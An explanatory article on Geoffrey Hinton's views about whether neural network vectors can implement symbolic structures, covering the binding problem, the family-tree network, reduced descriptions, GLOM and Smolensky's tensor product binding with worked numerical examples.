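# Can neural vectors implement symbolic structure? Geoffrey Hinton's argument and what it means for interpreting neural networks

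## What is the dispute between symbols and vectors about?

Symbol systems and neural networks process information in different ways. A symbol system works on discrete tokens, such as the words of a sentence or the signs in a formula, and follows explicit rules for rearranging them. A neural network works on lists of numbers, which it multiplies, adds up and passes through simple functions. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, so programmers do not write its rules. Neural networks are now the best programs at logic, grammar and computer code, although all three seem naturally suited to symbol systems.

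Researchers disagree about what this means. Symbols may never have been needed inside an intelligent machine, or the networks may have learned to build symbolic structures out of numbers, in a form that people do not easily recognise. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since the 1980s that vectors (lists of numbers) can do what symbolic structures do. The answer affects what people should look for inside a network when they want to know how it reaches its outputs.

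### Symbols and symbolic structures

A symbol is a discrete token that a system can copy, compare with other tokens and combine with them. The word "cats" is a symbol, and so is the variable x in a program. (Hinton has used the term "symbol" more broadly, for any small representation that gives access to a fuller one.) A symbolic structure is a set of symbols whose arrangement matters. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but differ in meaning because "cats" and "dogs" have traded places. Cognitive scientists call the elements of a structure its fillers and the positions its roles. In the first sentence, the filler "cats" has the role of subject, and in the second it has the role of object. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives parallel cases from other fields. In arithmetic, 4 − 7 differs from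 7 − 4; in logic, "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P"; and in code, concatenate(x, y) differs from concatenate(y, x).

Symbols are appealing as a model of thought because a rule can work on their form alone. Given "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale", a machine can conclude that Moby Dick is a mammal without knowing anything about whales. It checks that the same token appears in both premises, then copies the remaining tokens into the right places. The same procedure works for sparrows and birds. Logicians from Gottlob Frege to Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell turned reasoning into the manipulation of meaningless tokens by purely formal rules. Alan Turing's abstract machine, which reads and writes marks on a tape, showed how a mechanism could follow such rules. Linguists independently developed a similar view, and usually draw a sentence as a tree with words at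 the ends of its branches.

Early researchers in artificial intelligence made this into a theory of intelligence in general. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains physical patterns, called symbols, which combine into larger expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. The claim of necessity is the bolder one, because it implies that anything intelligent, including a brain, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Philosophers had a related idea, the language of thought hypothesis, according to which thinking takes place in a mental language whose words combine into sentences. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Rescorla,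 2019) traces the idea back to medieval authors and dates its revival to Jerry Fodor's 1975 book. On this view, a person who reasons about Moby Dick goes through a series of mental states that each contain one of the sentences above. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by Fodor and Pylyshyn, later used the hypothesis to argue against neural networks. The argument was based on systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".

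### Vectors in place of symbols

A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which holds a number called its activation. A unit computes its activation from a weighted sum of the activations of the units that feed into it. The activations of a group of units at one moment form an activation vector.

Such a vector can represent things in more than one way. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) begins with the simplest, a local representation, in which each entity has its own unit. One unit stands for chimpanzees and another for gorillas, so anyone with a list of what each unit stands for can tell what the network represents. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities, so no single unit stands for chimpanzees.

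In return, distributed patterns let the network generalise. Suppose it learns that chimpanzees like onions. With local units, this changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit but leaves the gorilla unit as it was, unless some extra process updates it. With distributed patterns, the two apes share much of their activity, so changing what the chimpanzee pattern causes also changes what the gorilla pattern causes, and the network's estimate that gorillas like onions rises. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, the estimate falls again. Ordinary symbols have no such built-in similarity. Hinton said in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, that one can tell only whether two symbols are the same or different, whereas the vector for "cat" captures a good deal about the word.

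Large language models use vectors on a far larger scale. Nearly all of them are transformers, the network design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe what a layer does to them as two additions:

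new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each token's vector separately. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that attention in these models reads only the current and earlier positions, which matters for word order.

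The result is one vector per token per layer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, has 24 layers, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that each of the model's vectors contains 2,880 numbers. If each word of "cats chase dogs" is one token, the layers produce 72 vectors for that sentence, or 207,360 numbers. A 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so it produces almost two million numbers for the same sentence. The numbers are unlabeled and are not arranged in a tree.

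### The binding problem

Can such vectors hold a structure at all? The obvious way to build a vector for a sentence is to add up the vectors of its words, and it fails at once. Let "cats" be [1, 4], "chase" be [2, 0] and "dogs" be [3, 1]. Then:

cats + chase + dogs = [1, 4] + [2, 0] + [3, 1] = [6, 5]

dogs + chase + cats = [3, 1] + [2, 0] + [1, 4] = [6, 5]

Addition gives the same result in any order, so while the sum may record which words are present, it does not record who is chasing whom. Longer vectors would not fix this.

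This is an instance of the binding problem, the problem of representing which pieces of information belong together. It also arises in vision. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a scene's feature code, which lists the features present, from its object code, which lists the objects. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same feature code as a picture of a blue square and a red circle, because both contain red, blue, square and circle, but the two pictures have different object codes.

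One remedy is to give each role its own units. In the 1986 chapter, Hinton and his co-authors put the pattern for chimpanzees in an "agent" module and the pattern for onions in a "patient" module, so that swapping the two produces a different overall state. This makes the roles local while the fillers stay distributed. It works, but it requires a separate block of units for every role, and a connection learned for chimpanzees as agents does not automatically apply to chimpanzees as patients. Another remedy keeps the addition but uses one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object. With 10,000 nouns and ten roles, a model would have to learn 100,000 vectors, and McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way. They favour the tensor product representation, which multiplies each filler vector with a role vector before summing.

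A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token and has information about position, so it does more than add up its words. But the binding problem returns whenever attention gathers material from several tokens into one vector, because that vector has to hold several things at once, along with some record of which belong together.

### What it takes to implement a symbol system

In the 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues saw distributed representations as one way of implementing the symbolic schemes of the day, with useful properties of its own, and warned against treating them as an alternative to those schemes. This view is informative only if "implementing" is defined precisely.

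The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how easy it is to map physical states to symbols. A rock's exact physical state never repeats between 12:00 and 12:07, so we can label all its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and all its states during the other minutes "B". Under this labelling, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as a machine that alternates between two states would. Suitable labels can match the rock to any finite machine without inputs. If implementation required only a mapping from physical states to symbols, the rock would therefore implement every such machine.

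Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that Putnam's labels record only what happened on one occasion. A machine's rules also cover what it would do in other circumstances, including in states that it never reaches on a given run. His stricter definition runs roughly as follows:

*A physical system implements a formal machine if some mapping from physical states onto the machine's formal states satisfies this condition: for every rule "P leads to Q", if the system is in a physical state that maps to P, this causes it to move into a state that maps to Q.*

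The condition has to hold for every rule, regardless of how the system reached its state. Even then, it is too easy to meet. Chalmers proved that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial (a part that stays wherever one sets it) meets it for every finite machine without inputs. To fix this, he used formal machines whose states have parts, and required the physical system to divide into corresponding parts with corresponding causal relations. This is a natural requirement for symbolic structures, since they are made of parts.

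Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn the idea into something one can test on a neural network. Let L be the network and H the symbolic model that it supposedly implements. Let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions on L, such as overwriting the activation of some units, into interventions on H. In its exact form their condition is

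τ(Run(L after intervention i)) = Run(H after intervention ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, changing the network, running it and translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the change and running the symbolic model.

In their worked example, the symbolic model is a logic circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It computes whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. In the network, two hidden units handle the first comparison, with activations max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If the inputs match, both units are at 0; if not, one is at 1 and the other at 0. The symbolic state "match" therefore corresponds to the two activations being equal. Neither unit is enough to identify that state, since the first unit, for example, is at 0 both for the inputs 1, 1, which match, and for 0, 1, which do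 not. When the network runs on 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answers disagree and the output is "false". Replacing the two hidden activations with their values from a run in which the first two inputs matched should, according to the circuit, flip the output to "true", and it does.

A system, then, implements a symbolic structure when its states can be mapped to symbolic states so that its changes match the changes in the symbolic structure, including those that would follow if someone intervened. Nothing in the network has to look like a symbol. But this definition doesn't limit how complicated the mapping may be, so the problem raised by the rock can recur. Barez and colleagues report a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any symbolic model.

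### Three questions

With this definition it is possible to pull apart three questions that often run together in the dispute.

1. Can vectors implement symbolic structures?
2. Do trained networks in fact implement them?
3. Can people read the result?

One working construction is enough to prove mathematically that vectors can implement symbols. Finding out whether trained networks do so takes experiments, because training may not produce the construction used in the proof. McCoy and his co-authors hypothesize that, at least in many cases, standard networks arrive at symbolic structure on their own. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe a spectrum of possibilities. At one end, networks simply implement traditional symbol systems. At the other, they differ from those systems so thoroughly that theories of the mind should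 drop symbols altogether. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

Whether people can read a vector is also a separate question from whether it has symbolic structure. If we write A as 1, B as 2 and C as 3, the pair CA becomes the vector [3, 1], which is easy to read. If we then replace each vector [x, y] with [2x + 3y, x − y], CA becomes [9, 2] and AC becomes [11, −2]. This loses no information, and a network can undo it with a few multiplications and additions, but a person looking at [9, 2] can't see the letters. Conversely, researchers found a component of one language model's vectors that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge. People can read that component, but by itself it has no fillers or roles.

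Most of the evidence on trained networks comes from two tools. One is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the subject of a sentence, from a network's activation vectors. If the probe does well on new examples, the information is probably present in the vectors, though the network may never use it. Huang and colleagues used probes to measure binding in image models. They found that the single vector meant to summarise a picture held less than half of the information about which objects were in it, while the vectors for the picture's patches together held nearly all of it.

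A causal intervention tests whether a network uses the information in an activation vector. The researcher edits the vector and checks whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. For instance, they might copy the part that supposedly encodes the subject from a run on "dogs chase cats" into a run on "cats chase dogs", then ask who is doing the chasing. If the answer switches to dogs, the copied part carries information that the network relies on. If researchers delete a piece of information and nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may also store it elsewhere.

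## What does Hinton claim about symbols and vectors?

In the 1980s, Hinton argued that vectors are a good way to build the symbolic structures that psychology and artificial intelligence already used. If he was right, the same machine can be described as both a neural network and a symbol system. In 2020, he said that symbols exist only in the outside world and that the brain works on vectors, which seems to rule out the symbolic description. He has also changed what he means by "symbol" over the years, so his texts are easiest to follow in chronological order.

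### Implementation, with a proviso

The first claim, from the 1986 chapter, is that distributed representations implement symbolic schemes. Hinton and colleagues had two such schemes in mind. A semantic network stores knowledge as a graph, for example with nodes for John and Mary joined by a link labeled "hit". A production system is a collection of if-then rules that act on a store of symbols. They added that the symbolic description may capture only the coarse features of what the neural network does, because the network has abilities of its own.

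One such ability is retrieving a memory from a partial description. Many people can immediately name someone who is an actor, intelligent and a politician, and they can often do so even if one of the clues is wrong. A conventional computer stores each item at an address, so it needs either the address or a long search to find the item. In a distributed memory, the clues switch on some of the units, those units excite or inhibit others, and the activity settles into the pattern that fits best. Because all the patterns share the same connections, the network sometimes settles into a mixture of several stored patterns, and it may have no way to distinguish the mixture from a real memory.

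A network can also apply many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant. Writing out the semantic network behind such a memory would capture the stored facts, but wouldn't let someone predict the mixtures or the partly applied rules. Hinton and his co-authors expected the network's changes to match the symbolic rules only approximately, so the 1986 chapter uses "implementing" more loosely than the strict definition given earlier, which requires a match in every case.

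### The family-tree network

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on facts about two families. Earlier networks had generalised sensibly when similar things were represented by similar patterns, but the experimenter had chosen those patterns. Hinton wanted a network that would find suitable patterns itself.

The families, one English and one Italian, have twelve members each and family trees of exactly the same shape. Each fact about them is a triple such as "Colin has-uncle Arthur". The network receives the first two terms and has to produce the third. Information passes through five layers:

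1. The input layer has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. To ask for Colin's uncles, the experimenter switches on the units for Colin and has-uncle.
2. The second layer turns the person into a vector of six numbers and the relationship into another vector.
3. The third layer combines the two vectors.
4. The fourth layer holds the predicted features of the answer.
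5. The output layer again has one unit for each person, and every correct answer should switch on.

A unit's activation is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the weighted sum of its inputs, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Training used backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts that weight slightly to reduce the error.

The input layer is designed to carry no information about which people are similar. It represents each person as a list of 24 numbers, with a 1 in a different place for each person and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying two people's lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives 1 if they are the same person and 0 if they are not. By this measure, Colin is no more similar to his sister Charlotte than to an Italian grandfather. Any similarity between different people has to develop in the second layer.

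*Kinship domain (relational)* (Hinton, 1990), the note published with the data, gives 104 pairs of inputs and outputs. Decades later Hinton remembered 112 examples, eight of them for testing. Both totals are right, because eight of the 104 questions have two answers, which makes 112 separate facts. Colin and Charlotte each have two uncles and two aunts, as do their Italian counterparts. Hinton held back four questions, trained the network on the other 100, and did this twice from different starting weights. Across the two runs, the network answered seven of the eight test questions correctly.

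The network had to learn something about the relationships themselves, because memorising which people appeared together would not have been enough. Hinton pointed out that the person in a test question had appeared in training only with other answers, so the simple correlation between that person and the right answer was negative.

Speaking to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* after the 2024 Nobel Prize, Hinton recalled that the components of the network's six-number vectors turned out to represent sensible features: a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family. The network had learned these features without being given them. They made the task easier, because "uncle" could then mean "one generation up, same nationality". For Colin, who is English and in the third generation, that points to English people in the second generation, and further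 features narrow the choice to Arthur and Charles. Since the two trees have the same shape, the same connections can handle generations in both families.

Hinton called a unit that carries out such a step a micro-inference. In his example, a unit becomes active when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, as has-husband does in these conventional families. The unit then activates "old" in the answer. If the network learns that a new person, Jane, is old, it will predict that her husband is old too, even though its training included no facts about her marriage.

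Hinton later used the result to settle an old argument between two theories of concepts. *Lecture 4b*, a set of notes on his online course, describes both. In one theory, a concept is a bundle of features, which explains why some concepts are similar. In the other, a concept gets its meaning from its relationships to other concepts, which suggests representing concepts as a graph. The family-tree network learns features from the relationships in a graph, then uses those features to infer relationships it has not seen. On Hinton's view, the two theories therefore describe the same knowledge in different forms.

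The experiment is strong evidence that training can produce useful features, but weaker evidence about symbolic structure. Hinton fixed the structure of the triples by hand when he gave the first person, the relationship and the answer their own groups of units, and the network learned what to put in those groups. Programs that learn symbolic rules could also solve the problem, as Hinton agreed in the interview with Mitchell. Ross Quinlan, a specialist in such programs, used the same data to compare them with neural networks.

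### Reduced descriptions

A triple is a shallow structure, whereas the sentence "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary" contains another sentence with parts of its own. Hinton (1988) acknowledged in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* that structures like this were the obvious challenge to distributed representations. Nobody had yet shown convincingly how a network could represent them.

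He began with how an ordinary computer stores a sentence. It uses a record with a field for each role, and each field contains the memory address of whatever fills that role. The record for "John disliked Mary" has three addresses. The record for the longer sentence is the same size, because it also has three addresses: one for Bill, one for being annoyed, and one for the record of "John disliked Mary".

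In 1988, Hinton defined a symbol as a small representation of an object that provides access to a fuller representation of it. He credited the definition to conversations with Allen Newell, who co-authored the physical symbol system hypothesis. Memory addresses, phone numbers and the shelf marks of library books are all symbols in this sense.

Hinton noticed that an address, which normally reveals nothing about what it leads to, can be made to carry some information about it. If a computer keeps one type of record in the top half of its memory and another type in the bottom half, a program can tell a record's type from the first digit of its address, without fetching the record. More digits could carry more information. Hinton used the term "reduced description" for a symbol that carries some of the content of what it stands for. Library shelf marks work a little like this, since a reader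 who knows the system can tell a book's subject without opening it.

Hinton concluded that activity patterns in a network need to serve the same two purposes. A pattern for "John disliked Mary" should be small enough to fit into one role of a larger structure, and the network should be able to expand it into the full version when needed. The pattern should also contain enough information for the network to do most of its work without expanding it, because expansion is slow and he expected it to happen only a few times per second.

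### Three ways to fit a hierarchy into a network

Reduced descriptions were part of Hinton's answer to the question of how a network with a fixed set of units can represent a sentence or scene with any number of nested parts. He compared three ways of assigning the parts to the units.

The first method gives every possible part its own units in every possible position. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had built a network of this kind that recognised four-letter words. It needed four units for the letter H, one for each position, and four copies of the information about what an H looks like. This duplication let it recognise all the letters at once. The method fails for deeper structures. A room may contain a picture of another room, and recognising the painted room takes the same knowledge as recognising the real one. If each level down gets fewer units, there will be too few left for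 the painted room.

The second uses the same recognition machinery for all parts at the same level. A single letter recogniser processes each position in turn, and a small set of units stores the results. The network needs only one copy of what an H looks like, but it can no longer read the whole word at once. Hinton suggested that the slow recogniser could later train a fast one for each position.

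The third method, which Hinton favoured, also shares machinery between levels. The network works like a window that moves up and down the hierarchy. When it focuses on the sentence about Bill, most of its units represent the whole sentence, and "John disliked Mary" is a reduced description in the units for one role. When it moves down, that reduced description expands into a full description across the network, with John and Mary in roles of their own. The same clause therefore has two completely different activity patterns, depending on whether it is the whole or a part.

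Moving down corresponds to following an address in a computer. To move back up, the network has to remember where it was, but it has just reused the units that held the larger structure. One solution is a separate group of memory units. Hinton's other solution was to give each connection a second weight that changes quickly and then fades. These "fast weights" make it easier for the network to return to a recent pattern. Hinton tried this in 1973 as a student in Edinburgh. He told Mitchell that colleagues there had objected that neural networks couldn't even do recursion (running a procedure inside itself). His program performed recursion on a computer with 192 kilobytes of memory that about forty other people shared.

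The moving window implies two kinds of inference, which Hinton named in a longer 1990 paper, *Mapping part-whole hierarchies into connectionist networks*. In an intuitive inference, the window stays where it is and the units influence one another until their activity stops changing, a process Hinton called settling. The resulting pattern contains the answer. In a rational inference, the network settles repeatedly, moving the window between settlings. Expecting an old woman's husband to be old takes one settling. Finding out whom John dislikes, starting from the sentence about Bill, may take two, since the network must first expand the clause.

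With practice, some rational inferences can become intuitive. As the network gains experience of a subject, it develops reduced descriptions that make more of the relevant information explicit, so it has to expand them less often. Hinton suggested that this explains how a skill that once needed conscious thought becomes automatic.

The 1988 paper mostly presents a design. It diagrams how the parts might work together and mentions the unpublished simulations of 1973, but it does not report a network that learned to handle nested sentences. It is still the clearest statement of the implementation view. Hinton took the central device of a symbol system, a small token that leads to a larger structure, and asked what a vector would need to do the same job. He and others also built working systems, including a production system he made with David Touretzky. The work continued for two decades. Paccanaro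 and Hinton (2001), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, learned vectors for trees and lists of varying size. Sutskever and Hinton, in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships*, represented both objects and relationships as matrices and multiplied them to derive new facts about arithmetic and families.

### GLOM

In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) returned to parts and wholes with a different idea, an imaginary vision system he named GLOM, after the phrase "glom together". Different pictures have different trees of parts. A face, for example, has a nose and a mouth, and the nose has nostrils. A conventional program would allocate new memory for each node of the tree, but a network can't create units when it needs them. Hinton had spent years on "capsules", groups of units reserved for particular kinds of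 part in particular regions of an image, and he admitted that they had not scaled well to large datasets.

GLOM divides the image into small patches and gives each patch a stack of about five vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. In a patch inside a nostril, the vectors might represent the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. Each vector repeatedly becomes a weighted average of four things:

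- a prediction from the level below;
- a prediction from the level above;
- its own previous value;
- the vectors at the same level in nearby patches.

In the last of these, similar vectors count for more. If Lₓ is the vector of patch x at some level, the weight that x gives to patch y is

wₓᵧ = exp(β Lₓ · Lᵧ) / Σ_z exp(β Lₓ · L_z)

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, z runs over all the patches that x takes into account, and β controls how strongly x favours similar ones. Suppose that a patch holds [1, 0], that it has two neighbours holding [1, 0] and [0, 1], and that β is 3. The dot products are 1 and 0, so the weights are in the ratio e³ to 1, and the matching neighbour gets about 95% of the total. Patches that already agree pull each other closer, and those that disagree mostly ignore each other.

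The result should be what Hinton called islands of identical vectors. Consider four patches, two on the nose and two on the mouth. At the level of parts, they might settle on the vectors n, n, m, m, and at the level of objects, on f, f, f, f. The matching vectors show a tree with a face at the top and a nose and a mouth below it, although no unit stands for any node of the tree. Islands can also group words that are not next to each other, such as "slow" and "down" in Hinton's example, "Will this slow phrase structure grammarians down?"

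Hinton compared the vector that an island shares to the address of a node in a conventional program. Both identify a node and give access to its parts. An address is arbitrary, but GLOM has to compute the vector for a nose from the vector for the face and the position in the image, so the face vector must contain information about noses. This makes the face vector a reduced description in Hinton's 1988 sense.

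Hinton said at the outset that he was not describing a working system. In 2022 he and two co-workers trained a much simplified version on labeled examples, and it formed islands of very similar vectors over each object. This result supports one part of the proposal in a simple setting. Vision systems and language models did not adopt the full design.

### Symbols outside the network

Hinton made his best-known statement of the second claim a few months before the GLOM paper, in the MIT Technology Review interview *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020). He guessed that people would eventually realise that "symbols just exist out there in the external world", and said that inside us there are only operations on big vectors.

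Hinton's argument drew on an old debate about mental images. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn held that someone who pictures an object and rotates it in the mind is moving something like an array of pixels. His opponents thought the person was manipulating a symbolic description of the object. In Hinton's view, both sides mistakenly assumed that the mind must use a kind of representation familiar from the outside world, pictures for Kosslyn and symbols for his opponents. Language invites this mistake most, because words go into a person's head and words come out, so it seems natural that something like words should be in between. But light also enters the eye as an image, and nobody would conclude from this that understanding where the furniture stands in a room means storing pixels.

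Hinton's argument counters the inference from words going in and out to symbols inside, but it does not show that there are no inner symbols. People who believe in them have other reasons, such as the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed to. Finding vectors inside the brain would not settle the question either, because vectors can implement symbolic structures, as Hinton's own work over the previous three decades was meant to show. He was talking about brains, and results from artificial networks apply to brains only as far as the two work alike.

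Hinton makes his positive case for vectors in *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021), the written version of their lecture for the 2018 Turing Award. The paper contrasts a tradition inspired by logic with one inspired by the brain. In the logic tradition, a symbol has no meaningful internal structure, and its meaning lies in its relationships to other symbols. In the brain tradition, the network converts outside symbols into vectors, and similar vectors have similar effects on the rest of the network. Tuesday and Thursday, for instance, have very similar vectors.

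Learning carried over from chimpanzees to gorillas in the same way, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose Tuesday is [0.9, 0.2, 0.5], Thursday is [0.9, 0.3, 0.5], and a unit has the weights 1, −1 and 2. The unit's input is 0.9 − 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.7 for Tuesday and 0.9 − 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.6 for Thursday. If training changes the weights to correct a mistake about Tuesday, the unit's response to Thursday changes in almost the same way.

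Similarity between vectors can also cause problems. Someone who has moved a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday needs to keep the two days distinct. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues observed that the effect that helps a network generalise causes interference when the task is to remember unrelated facts. Patterns with no overlap would prevent this interference, but the network would then lose automatic generalisation, which Hinton sees as the main advantage of vectors. A vector scheme can therefore behave like a set of unstructured symbols, as the input units of the family-tree network do when they represent two people as either the same or different, with no degrees of similarity.

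Bengio and colleagues accepted the goals of symbolic artificial intelligence. They regarded quick, intuitive analogy as the basic form of human reasoning and step-by-step logic as a much later development, a distinction close to Hinton's between intuitive and rational inference. They wanted networks to do both. Their goals included reasoning in steps, recombining pieces of knowledge, and handling abstract variables, all with vectors of real numbers.

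### What Hinton has said since

Hinton gave his narrowest definition of a symbol in a 2023 radio interview with WNYC Studios. Under this definition, two symbols can only be the same or different, so the word "cat" is a symbol until a model looks up its vector.

Unlike a symbol of this kind, a vector can also be a mixture of meanings. The word "bank", for example, may refer to a river or to money. If the vectors for the two meanings are unrelated and equally long, their average has a similarity of about 0.71 to each of them, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Its similarity to the vectors for almost all other meanings remains close to 0. Hinton used this in the GLOM paper to explain why a language model can start with a single vector for "bank" and settle on a meaning in later layers.

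He has since turned this into a general account of understanding. According to *Geoffrey Hinton AI and Our Future*, an undated summary of one of his lectures, he compares words to flexible Lego blocks with thousands of dimensions. Each block has hands that have to fit into the gloves of other blocks. Understanding a sentence means bending all its words into shapes that fit together. In terms of vectors, each word ends up with features that are compatible with those of the others. The account explains a lot about how context changes the meaning of a word, but little about how the model keeps track of who did what to whom.

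In the interview with Mitchell, Hinton described the family-tree network as a tiny language model. Like today's language models, it converts symbols into vectors, lets the vectors interact, and predicts the next symbol, but it has far fewer layers. He said networks can imitate a system that learns strict rules, but handle rules that are only usually true just as easily. They weigh the evidence, which is much harder to do in logic.

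He also called machine translation the last nail in the coffin of symbolic artificial intelligence. If manipulating strings of symbols was the right method for anything, it should have been right for turning one string of words into another, but by about 2015 neural networks were doing this well. Their success is good evidence that programmers don't have to write symbolic rules for translation, but it doesn't show whether the networks learned something like those rules themselves.

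### Do the two claims fit together?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the changing definition of a symbol.

| Source | What makes something a symbol | Can an activation vector be one? |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 1988 | It is small and gives access to a fuller representation | Yes, if the network can expand it |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2021 | It has no meaningful internal structure | No, if its numbers carry information about what it stands for |
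| WNYC Studios, 2023 | It can only be the same as or different from another | Only if all the vectors are equally unlike one another |

The shared vectors in GLOM would be symbols by the first definition but not by the other two. Hinton proposed them four months after he told MIT Technology Review that symbols exist only in the outside world, so he probably had a narrower sense of the word in mind by then. In the same interview, he said that the field still needed breakthroughs in getting vectors to implement things like reason. He had stopped calling such vectors "symbols", but he had not given up on using them for implementation.

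The two positions still partly conflict. The 1986 view was that a semantic network roughly describes what a neural network is doing. In 2020 Hinton considered the idea of inner symbols as wrong as the idea of inner pixels. A symbolic description can therefore be useful to someone examining a trained network on the 1986 view, but only misleads them on the 2020 view.

The strict definition of implementation makes the difference easier to test. It allows physical states to be richer than the symbols they stand for. Voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, but engineers can treat them as zeros and ones because small variations don't change the result. In Hinton's networks, small differences between vectors are supposed to matter, because they make Thursday behave like Tuesday. One could take a network processing "cats chase dogs", replace the vector for "cats" with slightly different vectors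 that still stand for cats, and see how its answers change. If the answers depend only on which animal has which role, the symbolic description is exact for that task. If they change gradually with the vector, the description captures the coarse features, as Hinton and his co-authors expected in 1986. The 2020 position would need a stronger result, in which no assignment of animals to roles predicts the answers well.

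## How can a list of numbers hold a structured expression?

Hinton's 1988 design called for patterns that stand for a whole clause and expand into its parts, but it had no formula for making such patterns or taking them apart. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky supplied a formula for the basic step of joining a filler to its role. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) was responding to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks could not adequately represent structured thoughts. The paper was reprinted a year later in *Connectionist Symbol Processing*, a collection that Hinton edited.

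### Multiplying fillers by roles

To encode a structure, Smolensky multiplies each filler vector with the vector for its role and adds up the results:

S = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and keeps all the products. Two vectors of two numbers each give four products, which we can write as a two-by-two table or a list of four numbers. In a network, each product has its own unit.

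Take "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb to keep the numbers few. Let the vectors be:

cats = (2, 1), dogs = (−1, 3)

subject = (1, 0), object = (0.6, 0.8)

The two products and their sum are:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| cats ⊗ subject | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dogs ⊗ object | (−0.6, −0.8) | (1.8, 2.4) |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | (1.4, −0.8) | (2.8, 2.4) |

For "dogs chase cats", the same procedure gives the rows (0.2, 1.6) and (3.6, 0.8). The two sentences have different vectors, whereas just adding the fillers gives (1, 4) for both.

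The older remedy of giving each role its own block of units is a special case of Smolensky's formula. If the object vector is (0, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8), the table for "cats chase dogs" has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 3). Its first column is the vector for cats and its second is the vector for dogs, so each column is a separate block. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier schemes for putting structures into networks also fit his formula, with different choices of filler and role vectors. The general case also spreads the roles over many units. In the list (1.4, −0.8, 2.8, 2.4), no number depends on cats alone.

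### Getting the parts back

Recovering the subject takes a vector that responds to the subject role and ignores the object role. Mathematicians call it a dual vector. Its dot product with (1, 0) has to be 1, and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) has to be 0. The only vector that meets both conditions is (1, −0.75). Multiplying each row of the table by it gives:

1.4 × 1 + (−0.8) × (−0.75) = 2

2.8 × 1 + 2.4 × (−0.75) = 1

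The result is (2, 1), exactly the vector for cats. The dual vector for the object role, (0, 1.25), gives (−1, 3), the vector for dogs. For the reversed sentence, the same two dual vectors give dogs as the subject and cats as the object.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, set out the reason in one line. If u is the dual vector for the first role, then

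S u = f₁(r₁ · u) + f₂(r₂ · u) + … = f₁ × 1 + f₂ × 0 + … = f₁

This works for any number of pairs as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we add a verb role, (0, 1), to the example. This vector equals 1.25 times the object vector minus 0.75 times the subject vector, so any vector whose dot product with both the subject and object vectors is zero also has a zero dot product with the verb vector. The verb therefore has no dual vector. We can avoid this problem by using linearly independent role vectors of three numbers. In general, exact unbinding needs role vectors with at least as many numbers as there are roles in use.

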